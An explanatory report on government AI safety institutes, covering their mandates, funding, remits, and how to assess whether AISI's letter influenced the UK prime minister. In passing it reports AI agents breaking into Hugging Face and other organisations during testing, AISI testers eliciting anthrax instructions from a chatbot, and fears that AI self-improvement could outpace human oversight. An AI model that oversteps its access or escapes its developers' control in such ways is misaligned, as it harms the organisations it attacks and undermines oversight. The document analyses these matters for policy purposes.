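# How government AI safety institutes influence developers and legislators, and how their mandates are designed

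## What AI safety institutes are and what they can do

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, studies the harm they could do and advises the state about it. The first two, in the United Kingdom and the United States, date from November 2023. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, India, Australia and the European Union have since set up similar bodies. Most of them cannot order a company to do anything, so they have to influence companies and parliaments through test results, advice and the confidence other people have in their staff.

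*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists three traits that the UK, US and Japanese institutes shared about a year after the first of them opened. They were technical government bodies. They had a clear mandate on the safety of advanced AI, but no general responsibility for AI in their country. They also had no regulatory powers.

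The powers an AI safety institute lacks are the most important thing to consider when designing one. A regulator can demand documents, attach conditions to a product, stop its sale or impose a fine. An institute without those powers can ask for a model, test it if the developer (the company that trains it) agrees, report the results to the company and to ministers, and propose methods that others are free to ignore. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, does similar technical work but can also compel companies, so it falls outside the strict definition. Araujo and colleagues call it an "AISI-like" institution and compare it with the first wave of institutes.

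A body's name does not reliably show whether it is an AI safety institute. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered federal agencies to drop the term "artificial intelligence" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Most writing about the US body uses the name CAISI, which is also the abbreviation for Canada's institute.

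### Research, standards and cooperation

Araujo and colleagues sort the institutes' work into three functions. The first is research, mostly on evaluations, which test how a model behaves and what it can do in areas such as cyberattack or chemical and biological weapons. An evaluator might give the model a set of expert questions, or a simulated computer network to break into, and score the result.

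A recent American example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, built with CAISI and published in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the questions as realistic and ambiguous, because a method for making a useful substance may work equally well for a harmful one. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which answered correctly about half the time, with the best reaching about two thirds. A more worrying result for the design of safeguards (the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests) was that models that flagged a question as possibly dangerous still answered it in most scenarios. They also did not refuse more often where the risk was high and the benefit low. Scale keeps the questions private because a model trained on a test can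 score well on it without having the skill. The figures are the company's own, and they cover only written answers, so they don't measure what a novice could make in a laboratory.

Standards work turns what evaluators learn into guidance for others. In November 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that contains CAISI, asked for public comment on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. Developers may disregard such guidance, but in the EU the standards feed into regulation. Some critics of the first institutes thought this function duplicated the work of existing standards organisations.

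The institutes cooperate with companies, researchers and one another through joint tests, shared methods and meetings at which governments try to agree on what the evidence shows. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the US body is to be industry's main point of contact in government for testing, but also to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Critics have worried about the closeness to industry since the beginning. An institute that needs a company's goodwill to do its tests may find it harder to be impartial about the results, though IAPS also calls the relationship productive.

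### How the institutes came about

The UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, a small team of technical specialists inside government, in April 2023. It renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. On 1 and 2 November, the government hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where it turned the taskforce into a permanent institute. The US government announced its own institute the same week, shortly after President Biden signed an executive order on AI.

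Japan followed with an AI safety institute in February 2024, and Singapore in May. The European Commission set up the AI Office that year, and South Korea and Canada opened institutes in November. India announced an institute in January 2025, and Australia announced one that November.

Governments also formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. India has an institute but is not a member, and Australia joined a year before it announced one, so membership does not show whether a country has an institute.

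In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members of the international network of AI safety institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change and the UK's appointment as coordinator. The network has since published points of agreement and open questions on automated evaluations, and a best-practice document around the time of a later meeting in Seoul. The agreements cover how to measure AI systems and do not commit governments to act on the results.

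### The bodies in late 2026

AISI began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), but in July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, distributed DSIT's functions among other departments. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moves responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. Many descriptions still place AISI in DSIT, including the footer of AISI's own website at the end of November 2026. The same reorganisation created an AI Taskforce at the centre of government, unrelated to the 2023 taskforce. Jade Leung became both vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the new taskforce in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

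In the United States, CAISI is formally part of NIST, which belongs to the Department of Commerce. But two former officials told AP that the White House had recently begun to oversee CAISI informally as well. They described a request that CAISI's officials report to an office there (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, AP, November 2026). The centre had no permanent director at the time.

The UK and US rows below describe late 2026. The other rows describe how each body was first set up, and South Korea's also includes its later statute. Governments move these units between departments, so the parent departments in the other rows need checking before use.

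| Jurisdiction and body | Parent department or host | Legal basis | Powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office, since the July 2026 reorganisation | Executive decision | None; tests by agreement |
| US: CAISI, now CAISSI | NIST, Department of Commerce | Executive decision | None; voluntary agreements |
| EU: AI Office | European Commission, Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology | Commission decision of 2024, with tasks under the AI Act | Binding powers over general-purpose models |
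| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | Executive decision | None |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University, with the Infocomm Media Development Authority as sponsor | Executive decision | None |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, under the Ministry of Science and ICT | Executive decision; the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for an institute | None of its own; the ministry enforces the act |
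| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Executive decision | None |
| India: IndiaAI Safety Institute | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, through the IndiaAI Mission | Executive decision | None |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Executive decision | None; advises existing regulators |

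### From training to release

A developer first trains a large neural network on an enormous quantity of text, code and images. The network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of the data, and the training software adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers inside the network, to improve the predictions. This takes weeks or months on thousands of chips, and nobody knows exactly in advance what the finished model will be able to do. The developer then trains the model further, using examples of good answers, people's ratings and tasks that a computer can mark, until it follows instructions, uses software tools and declines at least some harmful requests. An institute could in principle examine versions from this second stage, but they change quickly, so the results may soon be out of date.

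Towards the end of training, the developer's staff test the model for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards, such as software that screens users' requests and the model's replies. They usually describe the tests in a system card, a report published with the model. Institutes most want to get involved at this stage, before public release, because the company can still strengthen a safeguard or postpone the launch. The UK and US institutes ran one such pre-deployment evaluation together when both still had "safety" in their names, and NIST lists it among the US body's work. Testing an early version may miss abilities that later training adds, but waiting for the final version can leave only days to fix any problems.

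Since June 2026 the US government has had a more formal, though still voluntary, way to get access to models before release. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the executive order behind it has a small group of national security officials build a classified test of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before they first go to "trusted partners", a group meant to include firms that run critical infrastructure. Those partners receive a model before everyone else, so the government's access period may end well before the public launch. CAISI has a part in the administration's testing framework, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White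 House*, but the order has the NSA decide which models qualify.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can offer it to a few customers first, widen access later, and still change or withdraw it. If it publishes the weights instead, anyone can download and run the model, and the company cannot recall the copies. An institute can then test the model without asking for access. CAISI completed an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. Such a study can warn buyers and inform ministers, but it comes too late to affect the release.

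Risks can also arise before a model is released, so an institute whose mandate starts when a model is ready for the public would address them late. Models have recently hacked into outside organisations, including governments, while their developers were still testing them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. AI companies also use their models internally to help build the next ones.

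### Whom an institute may influence

An institute's main audiences are developers, ministers, legislators and other government agencies. A developer may want a second opinion on its safeguards or the credit for having had one, whereas a minister may need a plain judgement about how serious a risk is. Legislators draw on an institute's work when they question ministers or draft laws, and they can also question the institute itself. AP reports that in August 2026 Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular systems.

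Other agencies often have powers or secret information that a safety institute lacks. CAISI's tasks include working with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies on evaluations. In October 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI would work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture and digital department on ways to contain incidents in which AI systems act on their own.

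One episode in London reached several of these audiences within a few days. AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports their conclusion that, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though the directors remained highly uncertain. Burnham read this conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November and called for an international agreement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that he asked AI companies to work with AISI on new standards and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He had also asked AISI to publish the letter, and two days before the hearing he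 had questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the pace of progress. It is hard to tell from the sequence of events alone how much of his position came from the institute.

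## How to tell whether an institute changed someone's position

Burnham's response to the letter from AISI's directors is something an institute would like to claim as a success, but he might have said much the same without the letter. Judging such a claim requires working out what changed, by how much, and what else could have caused the change.

### Four outcomes, from a citation to a law

An actor's position is what it publicly supports or commits to, which can differ from what it does. The table lists four things that can happen after an institute reports a finding, with the weakest at the top.

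| Outcome | Example: a developer | Example: a minister or legislator | Cost of going back on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the institute | Mentions the institute's tests in a system card | Quotes a finding in a speech | None |
| Changes its stated position | Supports outside testing that it used to oppose | Supports a law that it used to call unnecessary | Some embarrassment |
| Changes its conduct | Delays a release or strengthens a safeguard | Moves staff or money | The time and money already spent |
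| Binds itself by law or contract | Signs a contract that a court can enforce | Passes a statute | A lawsuit, or another vote |

The order reflects how hard it is for the actor to change its mind later, not how important each step is. A good repair to a safeguard may prevent more harm than a vague statute. Actors also skip steps. A company may fix a fault that an institute found without mentioning the institute or changing its public view of regulation. A minister may praise an institute for years and do nothing.

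Two kinds of commitment are easy to misclassify. Voluntary agreements that let institutes test developers' models count as conduct, because the developer can refuse a test or end the agreement. A promise to seek an international treaty counts only as a stated position until governments sign one.

### How officials use research

The American sociologist Carol Weiss, who wrote about how governments use research from the 1970s onwards, is closely associated with a distinction between three kinds of use. In instrumental use, a finding settles a decision that an official has to make. In conceptual use, research gradually changes how officials understand a problem, often without affecting any single decision. In symbolic use, officials cite research to justify a decision they have already made.

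Most institutes would like to show instrumental use, but Weiss thought it was fairly rare. She interviewed officials in American mental health agencies and described the results in *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980). Many drew on research as general background but had trouble naming a decision that a particular study had determined. Often they couldn't even say when they had made a decision, because policy had built up from many small steps. If ministers responsible for AI work the same way, an institute could have a lot of influence that nobody can trace to a report.

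Symbolic use causes the opposite problem, because it leaves a clear trace. A minister who already wants to announce something has good reason to quote a respected technical body.

In a 1992 article in the journal *International Organization*, the political scientist Peter Haas described "epistemic communities", networks of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject who share beliefs about what causes a problem, what counts as good evidence and what governments should do. Haas argued that leaders turn to these experts when the leaders are uncertain, especially after a shock or when a problem is too technical for their usual advisers. The experts then explain the problem and narrow the options. Their influence lasts if they get government posts, where they can keep advising after the crisis.

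Haas's best-known case was the effort to clean up the Mediterranean in the 1970s and 1980s. He found that the governments where marine scientists and their allies had established themselves became the strongest supporters of pollution control. Because it compares countries, this finding is better evidence than a minister's own account of what persuaded him. A common objection is that leaders choose experts who already agree with them, in which case the appointment results from the policy rather than causing it.

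AISI fits Haas's description well because its staff are specialists in a subject most ministers find difficult and because it is part of government. Jade Leung's second post, as security adviser to the AI Taskforce, is the kind of position Haas had in mind.

### Four tests for a causal claim

A claim that an institute changed an actor's position, conduct or legal commitments should pass four tests:

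1. The actor's position was different before.
2. The institute's finding reached the actor before the change.
3. The actor gives the finding as a reason.
4. The other causes at work would not have been enough.

An institute's finding can have changed a minister's position only if the minister did not already hold that position and the finding reached the minister before the change. If the minister already held the view, the finding may still have made the minister more confident in it. Meeting both conditions shows only that the institute could have caused the change, since newspapers, companies and the minister's other advisers could have caused it too.

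The actor's stated reason needs more careful interpretation, given what Weiss found, because officials who use research symbolically will cite it, while those whose thinking it has slowly changed may not. A missing acknowledgement therefore weakens a claim of influence but doesn't refute it.

The hardest thing to establish is whether other causes would have been enough, because that concerns events that didn't happen. Sometimes a change needs two causes. A cyberattack may prompt a minister to read an institute's letter that would otherwise have gone unread, and then both deserve credit. But if either cause would have been enough alone, the institute fails the test, even if the minister read its report and believed it. This is the right standard for someone deciding whether to fund an institute, who wants to know what would be lost without it.

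An institute can make these judgements much easier by keeping a dated record of whom it briefed, what its staff told them and what those people supported at the time. The record takes little work to keep but is very hard to reconstruct later, when everyone involved has a reason to remember events in a particular way.

### Why a citation is weak evidence

Some invented numbers show how little a citation adds. Suppose an observer thinks, before looking at what the actor said, that there is a 0.3 probability that the institute caused a shift. If it did, the actor would cite the institute with probability 0.9. If something else caused the shift, the actor would still cite the institute with probability 0.5, because the institute is a convenient authority. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

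P(caused, given a citation) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.27 / 0.62 ≈ 0.44

In 1,000 such cases, the institute causes the shift in 300, and 270 of those produce a citation. Of the 700 shifts it does not cause, 350 also produce a citation. The institute therefore caused the shift in 270 of the 620 cases with a citation. An observer who sees a citation should raise the probability that the institute caused the shift from 30% to about 44%, which still leaves it more likely than not that something else was responsible.

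The weakness comes from the 0.5. If actors cited an institute only one time in ten when it had not influenced them, a citation would raise the probability to about 0.79. So it matters whether a citation is convenient. A developer that quotes an institute's praise for its safeguards would probably have done so even if the institute had not influenced it. It is much better evidence when a developer gives an institute's criticism as its reason for postponing a profitable launch, because the developer had little to gain by inventing that reason.

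With the original numbers, silence is stronger evidence than a citation, because it lowers the probability of influence from 0.3 to about 0.08. But this assumes that influenced actors nearly always acknowledge the influence. If only 60% of them do, which may be more realistic where research has a slow, indirect effect, a citation raises the probability only to 0.34 and silence lowers it only to about 0.26. An institute's managers would then learn almost nothing from counting citations.

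### What AISI told the prime minister

De Zoete and Burnikell, AISI's director and its director of research, dated their four-page letter 29 November 2026. It was mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a more capable successor, which then designs the next. They didn't claim this had happened. The political journalist Josh Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes them as writing that companies are "now using AI to build their next models", and that there is evidence this is speeding up development.

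Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It also reports that the average OpenAI researcher now directs AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) whose daily output equals almost six eight-hour working days, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic has not yet recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model. The directors thought that further automation could speed up progress substantially as early as 2027.

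They also worried about partial automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to give some of the checking to other AI systems, and a missed mistake could affect the next generation of models. Existing safety methods may not help much. According to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), the directors wrote that nobody knows how to make a model consistently act as its developers intend, and that there is no reliable evidence that current techniques can keep more capable systems safe.

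Governments may also find out late. Inc. Russia reports that the directors worry that companies use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never sell some of them. Self quotes their closing warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". If that is right, a government that waits for proof will act too late, although the same argument could support acting on almost any fast-moving risk.

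The directors said they were "highly uncertain" about their central conclusion that capabilities could advance faster than oversight. According to Inc. Russia, they thought progress might slow because of a shortage of computing power, a lack of new training data and models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. They also acknowledged that many of their statistics were the developers' own estimates.

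These caveats affect some of the claims more than others. The figures on automation measure how much companies use AI, and a researcher who directs six days' worth of agent work does not necessarily make six times as much progress. The statement about safety methods is better founded, because it requires only that nobody has yet produced good evidence that they will work on stronger systems. But a busy minister could easily mistake that lack of evidence for evidence that the methods will fail.

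### What Burnham said and announced

On the afternoon of 30 November, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of House of Commons committees. He read out the directors' conclusion and told the MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and could do significant harm. The Straits Times reports that he found it "unbelievable" how quickly the subject had grown in importance since July, but that he did not want to be alarmist and did not think it was "all doom".

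His main proposal was an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which he hopes the G20 group of large economies will adopt while the UK holds its presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street sets out four "guardrails" for it:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
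- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Governments would find it hard to object to any of these, which may help in a first round of negotiations. The difficult questions are who the independent experts would be, what they could see and what would happen to a company that refused them. AISI is supposed to supply some of the detail by publishing proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Inc. Russia describes AISI's planned standards as voluntary and says they would cover risk management, the monitoring of advanced models and openness about automated research.

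The leaders' summit in Manchester is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham accepted that the world couldn't wait that long to act. If the directors are right that progress could speed up in 2027, much of that speed-up might happen before anyone signs the compact.

Burnham created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries. Most of his other domestic measures concerned cybersecurity. He ordered an investigation into a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, and a review of cyber defences across government. The government also promised to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to make ministers review whether the new rules should cover government services.

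Burnham did not commit to a law binding AI developers, and he gave AISI no new powers. The cyber bill applies to essential services, data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and the request that AI companies be "transparent and responsible" is still only a request. His party, Labour, had promised more before it came to power. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* quotes its 2024 manifesto, which committed a Labour government to "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful models. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, makes a similar complaint in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. He thinks the UK should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

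Burnham cited the institute and appears to have changed his stated position. He also changed his conduct a little, by setting up the committee and giving AISI international work. He did not bind his own government or the developers to anything.

### Whether AISI caused the change

There is reasonable evidence that Burnham's position used to be different. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the *Financial Times*'s judgement that AI seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for him when he took office in July. But the *Financial Times* made that judgement after the speech, when a story about a sudden conversion was more attractive. His government had moved AISI into the Cabinet Office in July and set up the AI Taskforce, which suggests he already had some interest in the subject. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* also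 reports that he told an earlier session of the Commons that AI posed "risks to national security". The emphasis on people losing control of AI, the plan for an international agreement and his decision to take personal charge seem to be new on 30 November.

The timing is weak evidence that AISI changed his position. The letter came only a day before the hearing, and officials would normally need longer than that to agree a cabinet committee, a set of principles and a plan for the G20. His conversations with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind took place the day before the date on the letter. Downing Street published the letter about ten minutes after its own statement on the hearing. The letter looks like supporting evidence for an announcement that was already planned, which would be symbolic use in Weiss's sense.

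However, AISI's advice began before the letter. 10 Downing Street refers to Burnham's conversations with the institute "over recent days", and AISI's staff may have persuaded him then, before its directors wrote the letter. A fair test has to cover all of the institute's advice. Without the dates and contents of the briefings, outsiders can't tell whether AISI reached him before the company heads did.

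Burnham gave AISI as a reason and read its conclusion aloud. He also seems to have borrowed its language. The Straits Times attributes the phrase that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" to the letter, and WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an AP report, attributes the same words to Burnham. But in 10 Downing Street's account, he also credited the leaders of the AI companies. A British prime minister who warns about AI is also very likely to cite his government's own AI institute, whatever changed his mind. If the chance of a citation was 0.95 with AISI's influence and 0.85 without it, the citation would raise a prior probability of 0.3 that AISI influenced him to only about 0.32.

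That leaves the other possible causes, and there were several.

**The attack on the DWP** forced some of the department's services offline in the week before the hearing. Burnham said that its speed and nature indicated the use of AI tools, although investigators had not finished their work or identified the attackers. He added that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, though IBTimes UK notes that he gave no breakdown. An attack on the department that pays pensions would put pressure on any prime minister to act, and it probably explains the cyber reviews without any influence from AISI. It doesn't explain why he talked about AI systems building their successors, since criminals can already use today's models to break into a network.

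The best-known incident of summer 2026 came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. A UK parliamentary committee asked the government in a published letter what this meant for the country's AI safety framework and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The summer's incidents are closer to Burnham's theme, because the developer had lost control of its own systems. They may have made him more receptive to a warning, but they were months old by the end of November, so they don't explain why he spoke when he did.

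**Other official warnings.** In April, two ministers had told business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that new models could do hacking work that once took rare expertise. The NCSC has said that the UK should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, and the Bank of England raised risks from advanced models in the week before the hearing. AISI's research may have contributed to some of these warnings, in which case they are not fully independent explanations. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) sets the ministers' letter beside AISI's finding that Anthropic's Mythos model was much better at cyberattack than any model it had tested before. ITPro also links Burnham's remarks to AISI's measurements of how long a cyber task models can complete on their own.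 AISI had estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut that estimate to under five months.

The developers are the most serious rival explanation to AISI, because they were talking about the same thing at the same time. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on 30 November Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research to improve later ones. Amodei presented the wait as a first step towards slowing recursive self-improvement, and he probably had it in mind when he spoke to Burnham on 28 November. The idea of an international response was not new either. In September several heads of state had issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit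 the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026) responded to it on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation.

Haas's work suggests why it is so hard to separate AISI's influence from the developers'. Their experts belong to overlapping professional circles and share many beliefs about where AI is heading, and the directors' letter relied heavily on data from Anthropic and OpenAI. Burnham may have thought that independent sources had reached the same conclusion, when they were relying partly on the same evidence. AISI did have the advantage over the companies of not selling AI. A prime minister who called for controls on the word of Anthropic's chief executive would have invited questions about whose interests he was serving, and AISI's letter gave him a public source to cite instead.

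Commentators have tended to credit more than one cause. The Week quotes Tom Ough of the website UnHerd, who thinks it took both the attack on the DWP and the letter to make Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. If so, which is plausible, the letter mattered but might have achieved little without the attack. The United States offers some evidence that alarming events are not enough by themselves. President Trump had seen the same summer incidents when he wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "strong and smart" president. But Trump and Burnham differ in so many other ways that this comparison is weak evidence.

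On the public evidence, AISI very probably shaped how Burnham described the problem, and it may have helped turn his attention from cyberattacks to the loss of human control. Nobody has shown that he would have stayed silent without it. The most useful additional evidence would be dated drafts of the announcement, particularly any written before he spoke to Amodei and Hassabis that mention recursive self-improvement or the Manchester Compact.

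## Choosing what the institute covers and paying for it

AISI's directors could warn Burnham about AI systems that build their successors partly because their staff had been measuring how well models do AI research. Ministers kept that subject but dropped others when they changed the institute's remit in February 2025. Any government that sets up an institute has to choose which subjects and tasks it will cover, then find the money and people to do the work.

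### Severe risks or social harms too

Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, announced the new remit at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, along with the institute's change of name from "safety" to "security". According to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The department said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

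Bias in this sense means that a system treats groups of people differently without good reason, such as software that marks women down when ranking job applicants. Disputes about free speech concern what a model refuses to say or which posts a platform's software removes. Both subjects divide politicians far more than nerve agents do, and an institute that needs the goodwill of American companies and the American government has an obvious motive to avoid them. DSIT did not give that as its reason, and wrote instead that the institute's focus would be "clearer than ever" and that public confidence in AI would rise, leading more businesses to use the technology.

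A narrow remit is defensible. Few people can test advanced models, and the UK already has regulators for equality and data protection. When the institute opened, no other civilian body in the country was checking whether new models could help someone make a biological weapon.

*From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024), summarising the IAPS study, reports that critics of the first institutes thought a focus on severe risks pushed other harms aside. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, made this complaint about the 2025 change because it explicitly cut out bias. Biased systems already affect people who apply for jobs or loans, whereas nobody knows how likely an AI-assisted pandemic is. It also isn't enough to say that another regulator is responsible for bias, because an equality regulator may have the legal authority it needs but no staff who can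 test a large model.

Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and he seems to have been mostly right. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) still listed research on how AI could influence people's views and on how society can cope with its rapid adoption. A job advert from the same period, *Research Engineer*, was for a post in societal impacts. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), written when Beaumont was AISI's director, lists among the year's achievements a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants and a partnership with Google DeepMind that covers AI's effect on the economy. These are social questions, though a government can describe some of them as security matters.

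Bias is the clearest loss from the institute's remit. Early in 2024 the institute published a small experiment on whether a model's career advice varied with a person's class and sex, and Beaumont mentions nothing like it in his review. Criminal misuse, which was added to the remit, is harder to trace. It does not appear among the research areas on AISI's website, although the institute offers that list only as examples.

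### Safety or national security

A safety remit covers accidents, while a security remit starts with threats from enemies and criminals. In practice the difference was smaller than the names suggest, because AISI kept its research on alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) and control (limiting the damage if it doesn't). A government that chooses "security" should still write accidents and loss of control into the remit, since a later minister could read the word more literally.

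The new remit also brought AISI closer to the defence and intelligence agencies. Kyle's department said it would work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research organisation. These agencies know things that an evaluator needs, such as which step in making a weapon amateurs usually fail at. Security budgets also tend to survive a change of government.

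AISI gives up some openness. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Some of this secrecy is unavoidable. For example, the reporter watched four of the institute's experts get a chatbot to produce instructions for making anthrax, and agreed not to name the system. But legislators trying to judge the institute's work can see only part of it.

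The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the AI industry, objected to the defence partnership. Khlaaf (2025), its chief AI scientist, argued that armed forces adopting advanced models also take on the models' vulnerabilities to cyberattack, and that an adversary may be able to extract sensitive training data. She feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear these systems before they were ready, and she wanted evaluation to be insulated from partnerships with industry. Unlike Birtwistle's criticism, her statement did not mention bias.

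AISI cannot clear a system for military use, but a defence ministry could easily treat a favourable test as clearance. There is little sign that AISI's civilian tests are lenient, since the New York Times reports that it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. But outsiders cannot check what it tells the Ministry of Defence. An institute that gets models by agreement would also be difficult to insulate from industry. On the day the government renamed the institute, it announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow.

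### Scrutinising an industry and promoting it

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the country's AI safety institute CAISI and said that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation for too long. He wanted the centre to help American companies innovate while keeping their systems secure. Its new tasks included studying foreign AI systems and international competition. It also acts as industry's contact point and opposes foreign regulation, so it examines companies whose interests it also represents abroad.

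Companies may be more willing to show an unreleased model to officials who want them to succeed. A commercial purpose may also protect an institute from politicians who dislike regulation. The US body survived under an administration that revoked the Biden executive order on AI within days of taking office, and it might not have survived as a "safety institute".

On the other hand, an official whose job is to promote an industry has a reason to play down bad news about it. The US Atomic Energy Commission, for example, both promoted and licensed nuclear reactors until Congress split it up in 1974, after years of complaints that promotion had weakened its attention to safety. The stakes are lower for a body that cannot license anything, but its test results are useful only if people believe them. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the Brussels think tank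 Centre for Future Generations, notes that the EU AI Office and Singapore's institute also have to balance safety against innovation and the adoption of AI.

The UK has mostly given the job of promoting AI to bodies other than AISI. Its Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British companies, has up to £500 million, according to DSIT's annual report (2026). An AI Economics Institute studies jobs and productivity. The October 2026 Budget also set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). AISI can keep a narrow remit because the government pays for these other bodies. A smaller country may have to put several of these jobs in one office. It could then at least give them to different managers and let the testers publish without approval from the staff who promote AI.

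The American change affected CAISI's daily work less than the announcement suggested. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, cites two sources familiar with the centre who say it has carried on testing and researching advanced models as it did under Biden. The most visible addition is the testing of Chinese models. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that compared their performance, cost and security with those of American models and measured how often they repeated the Chinese government's version of events. That last measure tests for one kind of political bias, a subject the British institute had dropped a few months earlier.

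Transformer also reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. This seems to reflect a change in what the White House wanted more than the 2025 remit, because the centre had published the DeepSeek study under the same remit.

### Testing, research or standards

Testing shows what a particular new model can do, which is what a minister is most likely to ask about. But the results go out of date, and the institute has to repeat the work for the next model. Research into better tests or safeguards stays useful for longer and depends less on companies' release dates, though it may produce nothing for years. Standards can spread good practice to many companies at little cost, if the companies adopt them.

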